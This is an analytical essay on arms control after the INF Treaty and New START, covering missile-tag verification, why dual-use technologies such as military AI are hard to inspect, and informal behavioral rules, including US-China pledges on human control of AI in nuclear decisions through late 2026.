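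"Political will" explains little if the only evidence for it is that a treaty survived. Kühn's comparison partly avoids this problem, since anyone can observe whether governments kept negotiating through a quarrel. But he concedes that he cannot isolate the effect of their willingness in any single case. Technology is also one of his three influences, which qualifies his 2019 remark about making technology a scapegoat. Washington's refusal to bargain over missile defense was political, but it also depended on there being a defense system worth keeping out of negotiations.

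### A trade that Washington refused

The dispute over the INF Treaty centered on a Russian cruise missile that NATO calls the SSC-8. Russia, in turn, claimed that the launchers at an American missile defense site in Romania violated the treaty, because they are a land version of a ship's launcher that can also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. According to Kühn, Europeans tried to persuade Washington to offer transparency at the site if Russia demonstrated the SSC-8, but Washington rejected the idea.

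Russian experts visiting Romania could have checked whether the tubes there held defensive interceptors, and perhaps whether the site lacked the equipment to fire cruise missiles. Western experts could have measured the SSC-8. But a missile's range also depends on its engine and fuel, so a display on the ground could not have proved Russia's claim that the SSC-8 flew no farther than 480 km. The United States did not attend when Russia displayed what it said was the missile's canister in January 2019.

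A trade would also have treated Russia's complaint as equal to Washington's, when Washington insisted that only Russia had broken the treaty. Still, the Russian concern had some technical basis. About two weeks after the treaty ended, the United States test-fired a cruise missile on land from the same type of launcher. The test did not show whether the Romanian site was ready to do the same, but a visit might have helped to settle that.

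Some Europeans wanted to deal with Moscow directly. Sico van der Meer and Michal Onderco suggested that European states promise not to host American intermediate-range missiles if Russia aimed none at Europe. Kühn replied that the EU could not negotiate over arms it did not possess. He argued that the United States had no reason to develop expensive missiles for Europeans to trade away, and that a country such as Poland might be happy to host them. He advised Europeans to make any offer together with Washington as long as they depended on its protection.

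The history of the INF Treaty supports his view, because NATO had deployed missiles in the 1980s that it could offer to remove. But he undervalues what Europeans can offer. American missiles need bases, and a European government could offer Moscow a refusal to host them. In December 2021 Russia proposed that both sides keep such missiles out of range of each other's territory, and Washington said it was ready to discuss limits, but Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

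### Monitoring missiles with tags

Kühn, Moritz Kütt of IFSH and Dmitry Stefanovich of a Moscow research institute worked out how states could check such a promise without relying on inspectors. Their scheme, from early 2023, limits where missiles may be but not their number. Russia would keep its ground-launched intermediate-range missiles east of the Urals, and the United States would keep any it built out of Europe.

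Each mobile launcher, or the canister that holds the missile, would carry an "active tag", a sealed device that broadcasts a signal. Ideally the two sides would design it together, so that both trusted it and the monitoring side could detect tampering. The monitoring side would watch the tag being attached at a place the host chose, away from sensitive bases. The tag would then find its position by satellite navigation, usually to within 10 meters, and transmit a report.

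The two sides would have to negotiate how much the tag reports. A live feed of exact positions would make cheating difficult, but it would also show an enemy where to aim, and a government that feared losing its missiles might fire them first. For Europe, the three authors suggest a tag that reports only whether the launcher is inside or outside the agreed area. The tag could instead report exact positions a few hours late. The delay would leave time to sort out a malfunction before it became a crisis, but it would also let a state move missiles unobserved during those hours.

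The host keeps physical control of the tag and could try to feed it false navigation signals. Receivers with several antennas can detect such attacks. Satellites could also locate the tag from its own signal to within tens of kilometers, which is precise enough for a boundary as broad as the Urals.

Undeclared missiles are a bigger problem, because a tag locates only the object that carries it. Russia developed the SSC-8 in secret, so tags on declared missiles would not have revealed it. A tag on a launcher would also not show that a crew had moved the missile to another launcher. The boundary offers limited protection, since a missile with a range close to 5,500 km could reach most of Europe from just east of the Urals.

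Kütt, Kühn and Stefanovich would ideally combine tags with regular inspections, and they present the scheme as a way to rebuild confidence and gain time for diplomacy. But the scheme still needs states to make a commitment that it can monitor, and in August 2025 Russia said it no longer felt bound by its own moratorium on deploying ground-launched intermediate- and shorter-range missiles.

### Why software is harder to check

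A missile launcher is large and has one use, so a tag on it is informative. The American political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why that matters in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), and Kühn cites their argument.

Vaynman and Volpe classify a technology by how easily an observer can tell its military from its civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. If the military version looks like the civilian one, inspectors have to look more closely to catch a violation. If the technology is widely used, a close look also exposes other weapons and commercial secrets. When both are true, the host may refuse an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance because it would reveal too much. They tested the theory on 24 military technologies.

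| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognize** | Best prospects: long-range ballistic missiles | Modest prospects: aircraft and warships, with restricted inspections |
| **Military version hard to recognize** | Modest prospects: nuclear technology, with intrusive inspections | Worst prospects: drones, cyber weapons and space weapons |

They call the last combination a "dead zone" and found that agreements had failed to emerge for almost every technology in it. By the same reasoning, most military AI belongs there, because it shares its methods with civilian software and armies use it for logistics and training as well as targeting.

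New START's inspectors had an easier task. The host covered a missile's warheads before the count, so the inspectors did not learn how the warheads worked.

Suppose instead that two states agree that armed drones may attack only after a person approves the target. A drone that needs approval and one that doesn't could look identical and differ only in a single software setting. An inspector would have to examine the program to check that setting, and could learn how the drone recognizes targets and therefore how to fool it. The owner could install a different version after the inspector left. The inspector could later use a digital fingerprint of the approved file to confirm that one drone still carried it, but not to check drones the inspector never saw.

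This makes some rules more realistic than others. The Washington think tank CNAS (2022) thought a ban on all military AI was probably infeasible but saw potential in banning or regulating particular uses.

Vaynman and Volpe set politics aside to isolate the effect of technology, while Kühn begins with what governments want. The two explanations are compatible. Interests determine whether governments look for an agreement, and the technology limits which agreements they can check on terms they will accept. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the superpowers' failure to limit anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War to the difficulty of detecting violations without exposing secrets. For AI, then, renewed political interest would be necessary but might not be enough.

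The largest AI models do leave physical traces. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the theory to an imagined agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a set amount of computation. Such runs need thousands of advanced chips, and power and cooling that outsiders can observe. But the same data center may serve companies and intelligence agencies, and records of its use could show how quickly a country can mobilize computing power.

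Daley expects these problems to reinforce one another. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use the doubts to demand more access. He proposes building monitoring systems that prove compliance without revealing other secrets, much as the covers did for warheads. He acknowledges that whether this can work against a hostile state is still conjecture. A threshold on computation would also miss many of the weapons in the 2022 forecast, because developers can train a drone's targeting program with far less computing power than a leading general-purpose model needs.

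### New technologies as tools of verification

The same advances can help inspectors. PRIF Blog's *Emerging Technologies* (2026) reports on a workshop that the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt held that summer on using new technologies for verification. Like Kühn, it attributes the crisis mainly to political causes, but it adds that rapid innovation makes agreements harder to reach. Drone development cycles, for example, have shrunk from years to weeks.

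The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections without Inspectors* (2025) examines how remote sensing could replace on-site inspections. Government and commercial satellite images could help fill the gap left by New START, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor's *Remote sensing could help fill void in nuclear inspections, report says* (2025). The inspected country can also help, as under START I (1991), which required each side to open the roofs of its mobile-missile shelters on request so that the other's satellites could see the launchers. This method suits limits on launchers better than limits on warheads, because satellites cannot see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

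Remote sensing could also support a ceasefire in Ukraine. Dando (2025), who heads test-ban verification at the Norwegian research institute NORSAR, expects any monitoring mission there to use several kinds of sensor. Dando and colleagues had used seismometers near Kyiv to locate more than 1,200 explosions during the first months of the full-scale invasion. Seismometers can show when and where a blast happened if it is within range, but observers need other evidence to decide who caused it.

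Better sensors do not always make agreement easier. Daley warns that the analysis that exposes a violation can also extract military secrets from data that looks harmless, including stored data that future systems will interpret better than today's. A government may therefore share less as its rival's analysis improves.

Sensors also cannot determine how much uncertainty is acceptable. In 1963 Moscow offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven. They could not agree on a complete ban, and that year's treaty left underground tests legal. An international group of scientists later spent two decades developing and testing a monitoring system, which became the basis for verifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The system has since detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. The treaty is still not in force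 because the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999, and several other states whose ratification is required have not ratified it.

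## Informal rules of behavior instead of treaties

In the title of a 2020 article, Kühn called arms control "(almost) dead", and by 2024 he and Heather Williams were calling it dead. They had proposed a replacement in *A New Approach to Arms Control* (2023), published in *Foreign Affairs*, and they developed it for the United States and China in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* (2024). They define behavioral arms control as informal initiatives that reduce military risks by restraining the actions that can lead to escalation, rather than by starting with the size of arsenals.

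They pronounce arms control dead, meaning the network of nuclear agreements that Washington and Moscow negotiated between the early 1970s and the mid-1990s, and they see no prospect of reviving or replacing it. The contest now has a third side, China, which never belonged to that network. Partisanship in Congress has made it hard for an American president to conclude a formal agreement and keep it. They also question whether AI suits treaty-style regulation, citing Vaynman and Volpe on technologies that are hard to inspect.

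Kühn is more worried now than in 2019, when he found it reassuring that the superpowers had taken a long time to begin managing their rivalry. He and Williams cite that history again, but they add that today's period without arms control may be less stable because three powers are competing and all three suspect that certain new technologies could decide a war.

### Conduct instead of numbers

Kühn and Williams base the proposal on informality, responsibility and "multidimensionality". Informality means that governments make joint or unilateral declarations instead of ratifying a treaty and setting up an organization to run it. Responsibility means that the rules concern conduct, such as where an army exercises or deploys, and that states avoid acts widely seen as making nuclear use more likely. Multidimensionality means that the rules could cover cyberattacks, space and AI as well as nuclear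 weapons, and that states without nuclear weapons could help to write them.

The authors acknowledge that this resembles Europe's confidence-building measures of the 1980s and 1990s. Under those measures, an army that has announced a large exercise near a border may hold it as planned, but a behavioral rule might require it to hold the exercise somewhere else.

Kühn and Williams hope that informal rules will serve as a bridge until formal limits and reductions become possible again. By their own standard, these rules must impose meaningful constraints and not be merely symbolic.

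### Three precedents, two of them formal

| Precedent | Form | What each side promised | What the other side could check | What it could not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Binding agreement without a Senate vote | To keep ships at a safe distance and not simulate attacks | Nearly everything, because its own crews were there | Why a captain broke a rule |
| Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement, 1988 | Binding agreement without a Senate vote | To announce launches of long-range missiles at least 24 hours ahead | Whether a launch it detected had been announced | The purpose of the launch |
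| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–92 | Parallel declarations | To withdraw or destroy many short-range nuclear weapons | Some movements, through its own intelligence | How many warheads the other side kept |

Only the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were informal. The two older agreements support regulating conduct, but they are weak evidence for doing it informally. Neither needed Senate approval, so they also suggest a middle course in which a president accepts a legal obligation but avoids the partisan fight that worries Kühn and Williams.

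The initiatives show how quickly states can act through informal commitments. President George H. W. Bush announced the American cuts in September 1991, and Gorbachev answered eight days later. Speed mattered because the Soviet Union had thousands of these weapons spread across its republics and would dissolve by the end of the year. But Russia did not keep all its promises, and the United States had no agreed way to verify which of these weapons Russia still had. The initiatives also did not lead to a new treaty, and thirty-five years later none covers short-range nuclear weapons.

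The launch notifications have lasted better. When Russia suspended New START, it said it would keep announcing its missile launches under the 1988 agreement. A modest rule can outlive an ambitious treaty if it is easy to follow and protects both sides from the same accident, in this case mistaking a test for an attack.

### What they propose for Washington and Beijing

Kühn and Williams want the two governments to discourage cyberattacks on nuclear command and control, attacks on early-warning satellites at the start of a crisis, and cyberattacks on ports, power grids and hospitals. A leader who loses warning systems may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming.

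Anna Péczeli develops similar ideas in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (2024). She works at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and has written with Kühn on the INF Treaty. She suggests a political commitment against any cyber operation aimed at nuclear forces or their command systems. She concedes that states could hardly verify it and would rely on the threat of a response in kind. That is a poor safeguard, because the response would be the kind of attack that makes nuclear use more likely. The victim would also struggle to tell spying from sabotage, since an intruder can use the same access for both.

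Her proposal for satellites is easier to check. The United States, Russia and China would agree not to steer their satellites within a set distance of one another's high-altitude satellites. She cites a Carnegie proposal of 700 km. States already track objects in orbit, so they could see a violation begin and have some time to react.

Kühn and Williams also suggest a pledge not to test weapons that travel partway around the Earth in low orbit and can arrive from an unexpected direction. China tested such a system with a hypersonic glide vehicle in 2021. Other countries can detect a launch into orbit but may not immediately know what the rocket is carrying.

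Launch notifications are probably the easiest of the proposals to adopt. China has exchanged them with Russia since 2009, and it gave Washington some advance notice before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. It carried out another Pacific test in July 2026, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. A standing agreement would make notice expected rather than occasional, so failure to give it before a launch would be a warning sign.

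Talks on doctrine would address the dispute over China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Many in Washington read China's nuclear buildup as a sign that it is abandoning that promise, a reading Beijing rejects. Talks could at least show each government which actions the other finds alarming. They could not prove either side right, since a state can break such a promise without changing anything visible beforehand.

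Some of the other proposals are more demanding. The two governments could limit their production of material for bombs, or Washington could acknowledge that each country is vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons. Kühn and Williams regard mutual vulnerability as a military reality, but American allies in Asia object to Washington saying so, presumably because they fear that the United States would take fewer risks for them if it accepted its own vulnerability.

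For larger groups of states, the authors recommend repeating the G20's 2022 and 2023 statements that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible. They also suggest that the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty jointly reaffirm the norm against nuclear tests. That became harder in October 2025, when President Trump announced he had ordered nuclear weapons testing. His energy secretary then said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

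### A pledge on AI and nuclear weapons

Kühn and Williams put AI high on the bilateral list. They want to prevent it from becoming accepted behavior to hand certain nuclear command decisions to powerful AI systems without human oversight. They suggest building on the American Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines that almost 50 states had endorsed by the end of 2023.

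The declaration is less helpful than it seems. Its first version, from February 2023, called on states to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, but Washington removed that sentence from the November 2023 revision, which Kühn and Williams cite. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment for their own forces in 2022, so the wording could still be used.

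President Biden and Xi Jinping chose a narrower text in November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

The 2024 pledge omits the word "informing". Suppose an AI system combines satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single estimate that an attack is under way, and a president reads it and orders retaliation. The president has kept the pledge because a human made the decision. The longer wording would also require people to take part in producing the estimate.

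In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite alarm reporting five American missiles to be false, partly because a real first strike would have involved many more. He knew what the alarm was based on and that the system was new. An officer who receives only a confident summary sees fewer details that could raise doubts.

Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, argued in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026) that the most consequential risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe, even if it has no authority over the weapons. The experts in the 2022 forecast expected AI for command and surveillance to steady leaders on balance. Either view can be right, depending on whether the people who use the system can still question it.

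US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, already uses AI in the way that worries Shanahan. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes the head of the command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to its mission. They help the command analyze and interpret large amounts of data. The 2024 pledge does not restrict this use.

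An outsider could check parts of a pledge. Governments publish doctrine and laws, such as the defense act Congress passed in December 2024, which made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people carry out a president's nuclear orders. A host could also show visitors a launch center and explain who must act there, but they could not see whether the software has another mode. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* compares this with the INF Treaty, under which inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. AI has no equivalent measurement, and methods for working out what a neural network has learned are not yet mature enough to convince all experts.

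From 1985, the Soviet Union operated Perimeter, a system that could let officers in a bunker order retaliation if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the leadership had gone silent. Moscow kept it secret, and the Western public learned of it only in 1993. Because officers still had to give the order, Moscow could have signed a pledge of human control without changing the system.

The rest would depend on trust. The United States and China would each have to believe that the other has no automatic mode, would not install one during a war, and gives the person who approves a strike the time and information to refuse.

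Self-interest makes the basic promise more credible, because few leaders want to let a machine start a nuclear war. Perry World House notes that governments have found this scenario relatively easy to disavow, although they have not formally renounced it. The exception is a government that expects an enemy to kill its leaders first. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. A pledge limited to the launch decision therefore has the least effect on the states most tempted to break it, and nearly fails Kühn and Williams's own test. The broader wording would restrict states more but would be even harder to check.

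### Whose rules, and would they last?

Kühn and Williams recognize that someone has to decide which behavior is responsible, and that the decision may serve the interests of whoever makes it. The United States and its allies wrote most of the recent guidelines. Research on informal institutions gives another reason for suspicion, because powerful states have an incentive to prefer institutions that constrain them less than treaties do.

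Their reply is partly moral. They think the contrast between Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine and American restraint might persuade other states to support American proposals. That argument depends heavily on who governs in Washington, and they warned that Trump's re-election could change American views of the world. They also argue, more practically, that Washington wanted help from countries such as India, Brazil and South Africa, which could demand a say in the rules in return. This is more convincing, but only for countries whose support Washington needs. Small states that could vote in a treaty negotiation may have nothing to trade in an informal one.

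They also concede that China may not be interested. Beijing suspects that bilateral arms control is meant to weaken its deterrent, and it says that preventing crises should come before managing them. Kühn and Williams read this as a complaint about American naval patrols near China. They answer that behavioral arms control does not begin with verifiable nuclear limits, which China rejects, and that it gives Beijing a chance to be seen as a responsible great power. When they wrote in April 2024, the two governments had recently resumed arms control talks. China suspended those talks that July over American arms sales to Taiwan, and four months later it agreed to the sentence on human control. Beijing seems willing to make a statement that commits it to little, even while it refuses sustained talks.

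A crisis would be a harder test of informal rules. Kühn and Williams point out that Russia and NATO have avoided fighting each other directly over Ukraine, which shows that a shared interest in avoiding nuclear war can survive very bad relations. But both sides had strong reasons for restraint even without a pledge.

Talks between the American and Chinese militaries are a closer parallel. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing AI dialogue that draws on the two countries' maritime consultations. They argue that such talks can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see a benefit. The maritime talks began in 1998 and continue today, but China cancelled them at a time of high tension in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

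### Norms or treaties

Péczeli disagrees that classical arms control is dead. She argues that states can adapt existing tools, from treaties to export controls, and choose among them according to the technology. She lists behavioral arms control as one of five informal tools, but would still use binding agreements where there is something to count or declare. Hypersonic missiles could come under a successor to New START. For missile defense, she cites a proposal for the United States and Russia to exchange their interceptor plans for about the next ten years, update them annually and give perhaps three years' notice of any change.

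She reaches nearly the same conclusion about AI as Kühn and Williams. She thinks AI's dual uses, the lack of effective verification and weak political will make it mostly resistant to formal measures. Informal measures are quicker to negotiate, need no ratification and are easier to change as the technology develops. They are also easier to abandon, and a government that suspects cheating may have to reveal secret intelligence to prove it. She expects norms to work slowly, by making some practices normal and others unacceptable.

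*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* also suggests that it may be too early for AI arms control, and points to confidence-building measures as another tool. Thomas Reinhold, a German researcher on arms control for cyber weapons and AI, thinks confidence-building alone is not enough for AI. The worked example supports him, because two governments can learn each other's intentions from talks and declarations, but not what each other's software will do.

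Informal rules can also be verified. The European confidence-building agreements were politically but not legally binding, yet from 1986 they allowed on-site inspections. The main obstacle for AI is finding something that an inspector can usefully examine. If researchers solve that problem, states could use the method to verify compliance with a declaration as well as a treaty.

### The position in late 2026

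Broad international statements on military AI have multiplied, while support from the leading powers has weakened. At a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed guidelines, but China declined. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024. A year later, over the opposition of the United States and Russia, it adopted another on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control.

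The United States and China have made more progress with each other, but little of it concerns nuclear arms. After the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, Trump claimed a "very positive response" on denuclearization. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026), China's foreign minister did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit.

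Trump and Xi made more progress on AI at their September summit in Washington. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese account added that AI "must be kept under human control". Lonergan treats the new arrangements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they neither limit AI nor include verification or enforcement. They also fall short of what Kühn and Williams proposed, since a channel for reporting incidents does not commit either government to refrain from causing them. By 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

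The November meeting in Shenzhen came closer to a behavioral rule. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent said afterwards both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but the wording is looser than in 2024. "Involved" is a weaker requirement than "control", and each government can decide which operations are "major". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

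Kühn has not written a journal article about these pledges, judging by the titles on IFSH's list of his publications to mid-2026. His articles since 2025 are mostly about European nuclear deterrence and why Russia did not use nuclear weapons in Ukraine in 2022.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for the statements to be followed by agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Perry World House sees more room for agreement on AI and nuclear weapons than on many other nuclear questions. It argues that armed forces absorb AI slowly enough for rules made now to remain relevant for years, and that this pace matters more than the pace of research. That would give diplomats some of the time Kühn counted on in 2019, although Strategic Command's description of AI as already integral suggests that they have less time to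 agree on rules for warning and analysis than for launch decisions. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
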